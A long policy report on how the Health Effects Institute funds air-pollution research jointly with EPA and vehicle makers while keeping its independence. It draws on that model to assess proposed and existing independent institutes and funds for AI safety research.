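# The Health Effects Institute as a model for jointly funded, independent AI safety research

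## How the Health Effects Institute takes industry money without industry control

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a Boston nonprofit that funds research on the health effects of air pollution. Its main sponsors are the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which limits vehicle emissions, and the vehicle makers that have to meet those limits. HEI's rules are meant to let sponsors fund science without choosing it, running it or editing it. According to HEI's *Annual Report 2024*, it has funded more than 390 research projects this way since 1980. AI safety research has a similar difficulty because the labs that develop the most capable AI models hold much of the money and nearly all of the access that outside researchers need, and they have a stake in what those researchers find.

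HEI grew out of problems with Section 202(a)(4) of the Clean Air Act, which was added in 1977 and required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their own emissions. The companies were producing evidence that could count against them, and the regulator had little reason to trust it. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, a talk he gave as HEI's president, Greenbaum (2022) called the result "dueling, defensive science" and said that it did not advance understanding. In 1978 and 1979, the EPA administrator and the heads of the vehicle companies agreed that they needed a better way to get science they could all trust, and in 1980 they launched HEI.

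HEI's founding chair was Archibald Cox, a law professor and former Watergate special prosecutor, who held the post until 2001. Congress asked its audit office, GAO, to review the institute. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) examined HEI's internal controls, the quality of its research and its success in reducing disputes over technical issues. At that point 24 automobile and engine manufacturers were funding HEI alongside EPA.

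The regulator and the regulated industry both fund HEI, in roughly equal amounts, so that neither can dismiss a finding as the other side's science. Balanced funding alone does not achieve this, since two sponsors can pressure an institute as easily as one. HEI therefore also has rules about people and procedure.

### Who sits on the board and the committees

Sponsors have a direct say in only one set of appointments, those to the board of directors. Greenbaum said that the EPA administrator and the core industry sponsors agree to the board's members. The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) adds that board members may not be affiliated with any sponsor. Dual consent lets each side keep out the other's partisans. Presumably it also keeps out anyone both sides dislike, which balancing the two sources of funding does not prevent.

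The current chair, Richard Meserve, is a lawyer who once headed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Board members do not make their living from the role. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Health Effects Institute* show that the chair received $25,000 in the year to June 2024 and no other member received more than $10,000.

The board then appoints two panels of outside scientists without consulting the sponsors. The Research Committee selects and oversees studies, and the Review Committee judges them when they are finished. The Health Effects Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies* bar anyone employed by a sponsor from sitting on either committee. Candidates disclose their affiliations and financial interests on a two-part form, and the board decides whether it can manage any conflict that turns up.

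HEI's strict ban covers employment, while it handles looser ties, such as consulting fees, through disclosure and judgment. Its strategic plan describes the separation more strongly, saying committee members have "no perceived point of view or affiliation with sponsors." Anyone copying the model should work from the policy, because it contains the actual rule.

### One study, from question to publication

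HEI's studies originate in its five-year plans. HEI consulted its sponsors, other officials, nongovernmental organizations and researchers for more than a year before settling the plan for 2025–2030. Sponsors have the most influence at this stage. They may propose questions, and they renew their funding every five years on the basis of the plan, so HEI has good reason to write one they find useful. HEI acknowledges that it has widened its scope over the years partly in response to "sponsor concerns." The committees of scientists make the final choice of priorities.

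Sponsors can also influence the agenda through HEI's special committee on emerging technologies and fuels, which advises on what will be worth studying next. HEI's conflict policy allows current employees of sponsors to sit on this committee, along with people from trade associations and public interest groups. The committee may not select, oversee or review studies. But a company that cannot influence a study's findings may still care a good deal about which questions get studied, and HEI's rules leave more room for influence over the choice of questions than for any other kind.

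The Research Committee and HEI's staff next draft a request for applications, which is open to scientists. Sponsors may comment on the draft but may not apply for the funding. One such request, HEI's *New Satellite-Derived Air Quality Funding Opportunity* (2025), sought studies that would quantify the uncertainty in satellite data on air quality, so that health researchers know how far to trust the data. Preliminary applications were due on May 27, 2025. Under HEI's application rules, only applicants it invites may then submit a full application.

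Once applications are in, sponsors have no role in choosing among them. Outside experts score the applications, and the Research Committee weighs the top-ranked ones for scientific merit, relevance to the call and what they would add to the program. Experts have a conflict of interest if they have collaborated with an applicant in the past three years, work in the same department or stand to gain financially. If HEI cannot avoid using such an expert, that person leaves the room for that application and does not vote on it. HEI does not forbid committee members to apply for its grants during their term, but it strongly discourages them from doing so.

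The committee's choices then go to the board, whose members the sponsors agreed to, for final approval of every study. This would be a serious gap in the protection against industry control if the board used its power to pick among proposals. According to the policy, the board generally defers to the committee on the science and focuses on whether the selection process was proper, including how the committee handled conflicts of interest.

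While a study runs, the Research Committee reads its quality assurance plan and progress reports. Outside auditors inspect the study midway if it involves human subjects or if regulators are likely to rely on it. Sponsors have no part in this oversight, except that HEI might send a sponsor's employee on a site visit when that person has the most suitable expertise for some aspect of the study. This exception is understandable, since some of the people who know most about engines work for engine makers, but it gives a sponsor's employee access to a study in progress.

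When a study ends, the investigators must write a report covering all the analyses they performed. They may also publish in journals, but a journal article does not replace the report. External reviewers read the report first, followed by the Review Committee, which had no part in choosing the study. HEI has two panels because scientists who chose a project and oversaw it for years have some interest in its looking like a good choice. The Review Committee requests revisions, approves the final version and writes a commentary that describes the study's weaknesses and puts its findings in scientific and regulatory context. Studies that were audited midway get a second audit. The board then approves how HEI managed and reviewed the work.

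Sponsors may not review study reports. HEI may ask people associated with sponsors to serve as outside reviewers of its special reports, which mostly survey existing literature, if those people have unique expertise in the subject.

HEI publishes the report and the commentary together, free of charge, whether the findings are positive or negative. A sponsor therefore cannot suppress an unwelcome result, and investigators cannot report only their striking ones. The reviewing is fairly cheap. In the year to June 2025, HEI spent $4.82 million on studies, $0.40 million on scientific review of studies, and $2.15 million on publication and communication, according to the accounts in its 2025 annual report.

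After publication, HEI has full access to the data behind its studies and requires investigators to make those data available to others as far as is feasible. This allows reanalysis, in which independent scientists re-examine another team's original data and methods. Health studies contain personal records, so confidentiality limits what can be shared. HEI reports that only "some data" were publicly released from its three large studies of low-level pollution, completed in 2022.

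HEI also never takes or recommends a policy position. It wants its work to inform regulation, and Greenbaum said HEI will have failed if nobody uses the work to make smarter decisions. But the board worried that if HEI backed a policy, people could read its later results as support for that policy.

Most of this comes from HEI's own account. The federal record of EPA's latest grant, as copied by HigherGov, a site that tracks government awards, provides some outside confirmation. According to the grant description, the Research Committee selects and oversees studies, the Review Committee handles peer review, and the board gives final funding approval. EPA, a sponsor, is therefore funding HEI under a written procedure in which EPA does not choose the studies.

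### How equal the funding is

HEI calls its core support "balanced," and people often describe it as half government and half industry, which looks about right for the 2010s. In 2011, EPA awarded HEI $25 million over five years, according to EPOnline's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011). It gave the same amount for 2015–2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*. Those awards averaged $5 million a year, when HEI's total revenue was roughly $10 million a year, according to its tax filings.

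The picture is now more complicated, because HEI runs three separately funded programs. EPA and the vehicle industry pay for the original one, on air pollution and health. Philanthropies and development agencies pay for work in other parts of the world. A newer program studies energy production, chiefly oil and gas, and its sponsors, as listed by HEI Energy, include EPA, the American Petroleum Institute, ExxonMobil and Halliburton. HEI's last two annual reports give these figures, in millions of dollars:

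| Year to June | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the air-pollution health program | 6.00 | 4.30 | 2.22 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 3.53 | 2.38 | 5.14 |
| Industry contributions | 5.30 | 5.27 | 5.25 |
| Other revenue | 0.15 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Total revenue | 14.98 | 12.97 | 13.25 |
| Deficit | 0.43 | 2.18 | 2.49 |

EPA supplied about 56% of the institute's total revenue in the latest year and industry about 40%, a reasonably balanced split.

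HEI's accounts do not show how EPA and industry split the funding of the air-pollution program alone, which is the program people have in mind when they hold HEI up as a model. EPA gave $2.22 million and industry gave $5.25 million, or 70% of the two combined, but HEI does not break down the industry figure. Some of it may be oil and gas money for the energy program, since the American Petroleum Institute and ExxonMobil are among HEI's supporters for the year. About $3 million would have to be for the energy program for vehicle makers to have paid no more than EPA did. EPA's contribution fell by 63% in two years, while the industry total barely changed.

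Timing may explain part of the fall. The previous five-year award, also $25 million, ended on March 31, 2025, according to EPA's *Health Effect Institute (HEI)*. The next one began only on September 1, so no new grant covered the last three months of HEI's financial year. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 379806*, a federal audit record for that year, gives a slightly different figure of $1.90 million in federal award money spent. The auditors made no adverse findings.

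The deficits were also probably less serious than they look in the table. In both of the last two years, HEI spent money that donors had earlier given for specified purposes, while its unrestricted reserves rose slightly, to $2.09 million. Even so, its net assets fell from $10.56 million in June 2023 to $5.88 million in June 2025, while its expenses were more than $15 million a year. Its net assets have been lower, falling below zero in June 2015, but it has never had an endowment large enough to let it ignore a sponsor's departure.

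The new EPA award is worth $15 million from September 2025 to August 2030, or $3 million a year, which is 40% below the level EPA had maintained since 2011. It comes from EPA's Office of Air and Radiation, which is responsible for air-pollution rules, whereas the agency's research office ran the earlier grants. The federal record lists the award under current agency goals that include restoring "American energy dominance" and "bringing back American auto jobs." These changes do not affect who selects the studies, but the government's share of the funding now depends on an office with a more direct interest in the results.

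HEI has said it wants to broaden its base of sponsors. If companies make up the difference, the committees could go on working as before, but HEI would find it harder to say that the regulator and the regulated industry pay equally for the committees' work.

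## What HEI's air-pollution research shows about its independence

The most useful evidence on whether HEI's rules work comes from studies whose results a sponsor had reason to dislike. An institute controlled by its sponsors would mostly report findings they welcomed, but an honest one would also report such findings when they were true, so welcome findings are weak evidence either way. Unwelcome findings are much harder to explain if the sponsors are in control.

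The best example of HEI's independence is its 2000 reanalysis of two studies that linked fine airborne particles (PM2.5) to earlier death. These particles are 2.5 micrometres or less across, small enough to reach deep into the lungs.

### The reanalysis of the fine-particle studies

The first of the two was the Harvard Six Cities study, *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (1993), in which Dockery and colleagues followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found that people in the most polluted city died at 1.26 times the rate of people in the least polluted one (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.47). Two years later, in a much larger study using American Cancer Society data, Pope and colleagues found a ratio of 1.17. EPA relied partly on these results when it set new national standards for fine particles in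 1997.

Industry groups fought the standards. Some scientists doubted the studies, arguing that they had not fully accounted for smoking or inactivity, or that a few years of pollution measurements could not represent long-term exposure. According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), industry representatives, members of Congress and other scientists pressed EPA to get the original data released, and EPA pressed Harvard and the American Cancer Society. But the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality. In April 1997, James Ware, a Harvard dean, wrote to Greenbaum offering HEI the data and asking it to organize a reanalysis. The American Cancer Society later did the same.

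HEI was then getting about half its money from 28 makers and sellers of vehicles and engines. It appointed a panel of nine experts to oversee the reanalysis, excluding anyone affiliated with the two studies. Thirteen teams applied. The panel checked whether the leading candidates had done advocacy on the particle standards, had close ties to the original investigators or had helped write EPA's review of the science. It chose a team from Canadian universities led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

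All the parties signed an agreement on the data in March 1998. The original investigators kept ownership. Krewski's team got complete access but had to work in a dedicated secure computing facility and return or dispose of its copies afterwards. Neither the team nor HEI could pass the original data to anyone else without the investigators' written consent. The investigators answered technical questions and could publish comments on the results, but they took no part in the reanalysis itself.

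Auditors first compared a sample of the study data with the original records. They found a few errors, including follow-up time missing from the Six Cities data. Restoring it added 928 person-years of observation and 14 deaths but did not materially change the results. Krewski's team then repeated the original calculations.

| | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Adults followed | 8,111 | 552,138 |
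| Cities with fine-particle data | 6 | 50 |
| Gap in fine particles between cleanest and dirtiest city (micrograms per cubic metre) | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Original ratio of death rates | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Ratio in the reanalysis | 1.28 | 1.18 |

Matching the numbers showed that the original teams had calculated correctly, but the dirtier cities might have differed in some other way that explained the deaths. The reanalysts therefore tested whether the association would disappear when they changed the analysis. They added facts about individuals that the published analyses had left out, such as physical activity, lung function and marital status, and facts about the cities, including income, temperature, hospital beds and water hardness. They could not audit the air-quality data in the American Cancer Society study, so they built a new dataset from historical records. Most of these changes barely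 affected the results.

The association did weaken when the team accounted for sulfur dioxide, another pollutant, or for population change in each city. It also weakened when they allowed for similarities in pollution and death rates between neighboring cities, which mean those cities are not fully independent evidence. In the Six Cities data, it dropped substantially but remained statistically significant once they included the general decline in fine particles during the study. HEI's reviewers agreed with Krewski's team that more than one pollutant might be responsible, and they cautioned that no single study of this type can establish cause.

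Industry had therefore got the independent scrutiny it asked for, from an institute it half funded, and the central finding had survived. The reanalysis also produced several results that an institute more willing to please industry could have emphasized. The sulfur dioxide result alone would have been useful to anyone opposing a fine-particle standard. HEI reported it as a real complication but still concluded that the reanalysis had not substantively altered the original findings. HEI later published an extended analysis of the American Cancer Society data that again confirmed the risks and found that deaths from heart disease might be much higher than previously thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009).

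This is good evidence against industry control, although the result probably hurt HEI's sponsors less than industry as a whole. HEI's industry sponsors made vehicles and engines, but fine particles also come from other sources, including coal burning, and some of the companies with the most to lose from the standards did not fund HEI.

### A correction that was awkward for EPA

The reanalysis cannot rule out bias toward EPA, because EPA needed the two studies to hold up. An event in 2002 tested for that bias.

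HEI had funded a study of air pollution and daily deaths in the 90 largest US cities, the National Morbidity, Mortality, and Air Pollution Study. Investigators at Johns Hopkins University asked whether more people die when particle pollution rises from one day to the next. They originally found that deaths increased by 0.41% for every additional 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air. (These were PM10, a broader category that includes particles up to 10 micrometres across.)

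In spring 2002, the same investigators discovered that this figure was too high. They had used a statistics package, S-Plus, to separate the effect of pollution from the effects of weather and season on daily deaths. S-Plus fitted the model by repeated approximation, and with its default settings it could stop too early. Stricter settings lowered the estimate to 0.27%, and a different statistical method lowered it to 0.21%, about half the original. The flaw could also make estimates look more precise than they were.

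Greenbaum described the problem in a letter dated May 20, and newspapers were reporting it by early June. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Pollution Deaths Overstated, Study Finds* (2002) predicted that opponents of the standards would use the revision to argue against them. The timing was bad for EPA, one of HEI's two main sponsors, which was reviewing those standards.

HEI assembled a panel to review the corrected work, chaired by Sverre Vedal, who had published doubts about the long-term particle studies in 1997. HEI's vice president, O'Keefe (2002), reported the halved estimate to a Senate committee in October 2002, in testimony titled *Health Effects of Particulate Matter*. He said that more individual cities now showed no effect or a negative one, and that the average effect held up when the analysis included other pollutants, such as ozone. HEI then published *Revised Analyses of Time-Series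 Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003), which covered its own study and others that EPA had selected, with commentaries from HEI's review panels.

HEI deserves credit for publicly halving its own headline number after the error was found, even though doing so helped the critics of an EPA rule. It did not find the error itself. Scientists at Johns Hopkins and Health Canada found it after HEI's reviewers had passed the original report, though the flaw was obscure and many other researchers had used the same software without noticing it.

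### Diesel exhaust and other findings about sponsors' products

HEI's work on diesel exhaust was closer to its sponsors' own business. Wall (2023) said in *Science (and Engineering!) in Action*, a talk at HEI's annual conference, that by the late 1980s HEI was building evidence that diesel exhaust could cause mutations and possibly cancer. Wall had been chief technical officer of Cummins, an engine maker whose chief executive had helped to start HEI. In 1990, EPA and California's air regulator adopted rules that cut the particle limit for new heavy-duty diesel engines, starting in 1994, from 0.6 to 0.10 grams per brake horsepower-hour (a measure of emissions per unit of work). A later rule lowered the limit to 0.01 for 2007.

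Engine makers were thus helping to pay for research on the dangers of their own product while regulators demanded expensive changes to it. But Wall described the research and the rules without showing that one led to the other, and he was sympathetic to HEI and speaking at its own event. Diesel findings may also have been less unwelcome than they appear, because a company that can meet a strict standard before its competitors may not mind having one.

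More recent results have been mixed for industry. The Health Effects Institute's 2025 annual report describes a study in which Perry Hystad and colleagues found that long-term national tailpipe rules had likely reduced adverse birth outcomes, while short-term local measures against traffic congestion had little effect. That finding supports the kind of regulation vehicle makers must follow. In the energy program, which oil and gas companies help fund, Meredith Franklin's team found that oil and gas activity was the dominant source of air pollution around its study sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. Jeffrey Collett's team reached a more favorable result for the industry, finding that Colorado's 2,000-foot setback helps prevent exposures of health concern among people living near wells.

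### What outside evaluators found

GAO's 1986 review was favorable, but HEI had completed only 4 of its 49 projects by then. GAO reported that EPA and industry officials considered HEI's work credible, objective and of high quality. Their agreement is some evidence of HEI's credibility because the two sides had been opponents, though both were judging an institute they had chosen to fund. GAO also found that EPA got $2 of research for each federal dollar, mostly because industry paid the other half. EPA considered at least 44% of the research highly relevant to current regulation and policy, which left room for improvement, and GAO suggested more open dialogue between HEI and EPA.

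The National Academy of Sciences was more critical in 1993. It judged HEI's research to be high-quality but lacking in relevance and timeliness, according to Terry Keating of EPA in Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*. The academy told HEI to improve its relationship with its sponsors, write a strategic plan, look for sponsors outside the auto industry and worry less about balancing sponsors' contributions. HEI responded by widening its mission and its board and by taking on reanalyses of other scientists' data, so its best-known work came partly out of this criticism.

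The academy complained that HEI had kept its distance from the people who needed its results, and that they were finding the results less useful. This problem was nearly the opposite of industry capture. Working more closely with sponsors was a sensible remedy, but it also gave them more chances to influence HEI's agenda.

Academic writers have been mostly positive about HEI. Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, concluded that by the end of the 1980s HEI's results had firmly established its claim to scientific integrity. But she also thought EPA had come to defend its science by pointing more to the procedures behind it than to the truth of its claims. Good procedures can win acceptance for a finding without making it correct, so the recalculated death rates deserve more weight than endorsements.

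Guston and colleagues treated HEI as a possible "boundary organization," meaning one that answers to both science and politics and stays stable because it must satisfy both. On this theory, HEI can resist EPA partly because industry is watching, and can resist industry partly because EPA is watching. But an institute could also satisfy two sponsors by avoiding questions that would upset either. The workshop also had some ties to its subject, since Keating worked for EPA and Charles Powers, who co-wrote the report, had been one of the two main advocates for creating HEI.

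### Slowness, the choice of questions and delay

HEI has remained slow by the standards of a regulator with a deadline. Harvard asked for the reanalysis in April 1997, and HEI published it in July 2000, three years after EPA had set the standards in dispute. HEI timed the project to inform the next review, which was due to shape decisions in 2002.

In *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*, Greenbaum (2012) in effect defended HEI to a House subcommittee. HEI concentrates on points where the science is both controversial and important to a decision, and was never supposed to replace the research that EPA, the National Institutes of Health and others fund directly. Its reviewers meet in person and always include at least two biostatisticians. All this takes time, but a faster institute with less thorough reviews might not have settled anything. That is a fair defense for disputes that last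 decades, as the one over particles has, but it is less persuasive when a decision must be made quickly.

A second criticism concerns the choice of research questions, where HEI's rules allow sponsors the most influence. Both GAO and the academy nonetheless encouraged closer contact between HEI and its sponsors. Greenbaum replied that sponsors advise on priorities but do not pick the studies.

HEI's choice of studies offers some support for him. Until recently, few studies had examined whether air pollution does harm at very low levels. HEI chose three teams by competition to look for effects in 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. Evidence of harm at those levels would strengthen the case for stricter limits, so an industry that controlled the agenda would have had little reason to fund such large studies. HEI also ran an experiment, MOSES, to address doubts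 about whether ozone affects the heart and circulation. Researchers exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone at levels found in outdoor air and at higher ones. A clear answer could have embarrassed either sponsor. These examples show that HEI can ask questions whose answers its sponsors might not welcome, but not how many such questions it has passed over, because studies that were never commissioned have no results to examine.

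Research can also become a reason to put off regulation. Later in 1986, in a report on air-quality standards, GAO described how EPA sometimes waited for new studies, which then required further reviews and comment periods, starting another cycle of delay. Even sound work by HEI can contribute to such delays. According to Truckinginfo's *Computer glitch may have overstated health risks from diesel pollution*, the discovery of the software error delayed EPA's review of the particle evidence when the agency hoped to issue new rules by the end of 2003.

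HEI itself also asks for more research. In the same 2002 testimony, O'Keefe called for a systematic effort, with substantial resources over the next decade, to learn which kinds of particle are most toxic so that regulators could concentrate on the worst sources. The question is scientifically reasonable, but it also suits any company hoping that its own particles will turn out to be less harmful. O'Keefe did not suggest waiting for the answer. He told the senators that the evidence had held up against most of the alternative explanations and that "a number of initial control measures are now moving forward." He could not say outright that the evidence was already good enough to act on, because HEI's policy is to take no position on regulation.

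### Why there is no clean comparison

This evidence doesn't show what would have happened without HEI, because there is no country or pollutant with the same regulator, companies and disputes but no jointly funded institute to compare it with. HEI also tends to take on problems that both sides already want resolved, so some of its success may come from their willingness to accept an answer. Other funders kept paying for air-pollution research throughout, and that research might have reached the same conclusions.

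HEI also did not end the disputes it was created to reduce. The legal fight over the 1997 particle standards went to the Supreme Court, which rejected most of the objections in 2001, after the reanalysis was published. Carmakers have continued to use other science when it suited them. When EPA was considering weaker fuel-efficiency rules for model year 2022–25 cars, the carmakers' trade alliance cited research that questioned the health effects of air pollution. E&E News reported in *EPA advisers got oil funding for studies against car rule* that two of the three researchers behind such work had received money from the American Petroleum Institute.

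Research on carbon monoxide provides the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In the early 1980s, EPA was revising its carbon monoxide standards based on research by one of its consultants, Wilbert Aronow. An investigation of Aronow's drug research then cast doubt on the rest of his work. GAO reported in 1984 that EPA delayed the standards and convened outside experts, who concluded that EPA could not rely on his data and recommended that independent groups do similar research. EPA turned to HEI, which organized a study at several centers and published it in 1989. According to Jasanoff, the results caused no political controversy, despite this history and their importance for policy.

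HEI clearly did better than the arrangement it replaced. But the earlier research had failed because of doubts about a single investigator's data, and a careful study at several centers might have resolved those doubts no matter who paid for it.

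## The case for an HEI-style institute for AI safety research

AI labs control more of what outside researchers need than vehicle makers ever did. A university can buy a truck engine and measure its exhaust, but it can't examine an unreleased AI model, or the records of how a lab tested one, unless the lab agrees. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), technology companies restrict access to data that policymakers need, and their research budgets are far larger than those of even the best-funded academic labs. Company researchers have no obligation to share what they find.

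Outsiders have good reason to discount research that the labs control. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years, says that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" on outside testing. Other industries have a poor record with the research they sponsor. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* cites a review of studies on sugary drinks, in which most industry-sponsored studies found no effect on weight or diabetes and nearly all the independent ones found harm. Industry influence often begins with the choice of research question. Disclosure is also weak. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a recent article on AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might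 affect.

The labs' safety findings may still be right. But a lab with a safeguard that works has no easy way to convince anyone that it does, so the lack of trust hurts honest labs too.

Researchers could refuse the labs' money, and some do well without it. Brundage's new institute, AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI labs, has raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wants for 14 staff over two years. Most of that came from philanthropies, investors and an insurance company, though AVERI also accepts donations from labs' non-executive employees. But AVERI is a think tank that does not conduct audits itself, and large experiments on frontier models cost far more. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a body to test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports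 that he wrote that its funding would "likely mostly come from industry," because it would have to pay for top technical staff and a lot of computing power. Hassabis has an interest in who funds such a body, but he is probably right that it would be expensive.

Relying on government alone has its own risks. Wallsten (2026) recounts in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million, and that the government renamed it and changed its mission within two years of creating it.

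Letting each lab hire its own evaluators brings in industry money but creates a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may end up "rubber stamping." It suggests alternatives, including industry-wide levies and funding pools run by a regulator, but concedes there is little evidence on how well they work.

An AI safety institute modeled on HEI would keep HEI's balanced funding and independent committees, with AI labs in place of the vehicle makers. Each lab would give up control over the research it paid for in exchange for findings that its critics might believe. HEI's reanalysis of the fine-particle studies shows that such an arrangement can produce results unwelcome to some of its funders.

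Much of this argument depends on one institute in one field. It also assumes that the labs will grant model access and that a government will pay its half, both of which are doubtful.

### Proposals with other models in mind

People who have proposed independent AI institutions have mostly drawn on precedents other than HEI. Wallsten, an economist who heads the Technology Policy Institute, wants a research center modeled on RAND, which developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence, and on the Santa Fe Institute, a small independent center that studies complex systems. He borrows the idea of a boundary organization, which scholars had earlier applied to HEI, but his solution to the funding problem is quite different from HEI's.

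Wallsten proposes that AI companies endow the institute with a single, irrevocable gift of about $250 million. That would support 14 resident scholars on a budget of roughly $12 million a year, close to HEI's current revenue. Donors would have no board seats and no veto. The companies might agree because they would all suffer if a preventable failure led regulators to overreact, and no company can produce credible independent evidence by itself.

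An endowment protects researchers from sponsors better than HEI's five-year renewals do, because a sponsor that has already paid cannot threaten to leave. But it also removes one of the pressures to do useful work. The National Academy of Sciences found HEI's work lacking in relevance even though HEI depends on renewals, so an institute with guaranteed income could easily produce even less relevant work. An endowment may also be hard to raise. Wallsten notes that the Santa Fe Institute's founders envisioned a $300 million endowment, and that forty years later it runs on $9 to $11 million a year with recurring deficits.

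The larger difference is that Wallsten's scholars would study competition, incentives and institutions, and he argues that they would not need access to the models. This focus avoids a difficult negotiation with the labs, but it leaves out questions that only experiments on the models can answer, such as whether a particular safeguard works.

### What the labs already fund or plan

The closest thing to an HEI for AI safety research is the AI Safety Fund, which makes grants to independent researchers. The fund began in October 2023 and is worth more than $10 million, according to *AI Safety Fund* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All four companies support the fund, as do philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. The fund has made two rounds of grants. A call that closed in January 2025 covered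 cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents, and the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks.

The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, administered the fund at first, which put a buffer between the labs and the grants. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the forum, the funders' own association, has managed the fund directly since then. There is no sign that the labs wanted this, but the fund's independence had depended on a contractor. HEI has its own board and committees, so it would not lose its independence if any single outside organization shut down.

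A month later, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a larger pool to pay for outside assessments of AI models. The plan was inspired by Germany's TÜV, a safety inspection system that began after a boiler explosion in 1865. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper uses spending figures from $19 billion to $100 billion, which would make each contribution about $10 million to $50 million, so one large lab could cover HEI's entire annual budget.

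Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, the fund would choose and pay the assessors, so that no assessor depended on pleasing the company it was assessing. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference. These protections are sensible, and HEI has no equivalent of the reporting channel. But the plan includes no government money, and they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first funds, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund.

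Common Sense Media, a nonprofit best known for rating films and games for parents, has set up the Youth AI Safety Institute to test AI products for risks to children. It starts with $20 million a year, more than HEI spends. Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools* that the institute's backers include the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, Pinterest and the Walton Family Foundation. According to Common Sense, funders will have no say in its operation or research. The institute plans to attack models to find their weaknesses, publish the results as guides for families, and develop standard tests that companies can use themselves.

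On paper, this promise is as strong as HEI's, but HEI also has a written procedure that outsiders can check. Without one, the public would have trouble telling if the institute broke its promise, though it may well keep it.

The labs' most ambitious plan is for a standards body. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. By September 24, the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

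The labs first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting.

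Under the plan, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. 李 adds that the group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

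Competitors have objected. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by October 20 President Trump had endorsed a basic framework for AI companies to regulate themselves, and that Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company were also working on versions of it. The government has kept some role, since the White House also declared that companies must report security incidents.

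A body that certifies AI auditors would do a different job from an HEI-style institute, since HEI neither sets exhaust limits nor certifies engines, but the two could work together. The certifier would need to know which tests predict harm, and an institute that took no position on the standards could study that question more credibly than the people writing them.

### How the arrangements compare

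| | HEI | AI Safety Fund | Pooled assessor fund (proposed) | Youth AI Safety Institute | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | EPA, vehicle makers, oil and gas companies, philanthropies | Four AI companies and philanthropies | AI companies, perhaps with philanthropies | OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, Pinterest, philanthropies | Not settled; Hassabis expects mostly industry |
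| Government share | About 56% in the latest year | None listed | None proposed | None listed | None announced |
| Who appoints the board | EPA and core industry sponsors must both agree | Not stated; the labs' forum manages the fund | Not stated; an independent nonprofit would run it | Common Sense Media recruited the advisory board | Not settled; a working group is discussing leaders |
| Who picks studies | Research Committee of outside scientists | Not stated; Meridian, then the labs' forum, administered grants | The fund would pick assessors | The institute, with no say for funders | Not settled; its main task would be standards |
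| Separate review | Yes, by the Review Committee | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Duty to publish | Yes, whatever the result | Not stated | Not stated | Plans to publish; no stated duty | Not stated for its own work |
| Model access | No equivalent; full access to data from its own studies | Not stated | Assessors must have "sufficient access" | Will test leading models and products; terms not stated | Not settled |

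None of the four AI arrangements has a government sponsor. Philanthropies partly fill that role, and they have no AI products to protect. But they don't oppose the labs the way EPA opposed the vehicle makers, so their agreement would count for less.

The Health Effects Institute's *New HEI Energy Report* lists 24 vehicle and engine companies as sponsors, so HEI could probably survive the loss of any one of them. An AI institute funded by three or four labs would be more vulnerable to losing a sponsor, so it would benefit from also having chipmakers, cloud providers and large business users of AI as sponsors.

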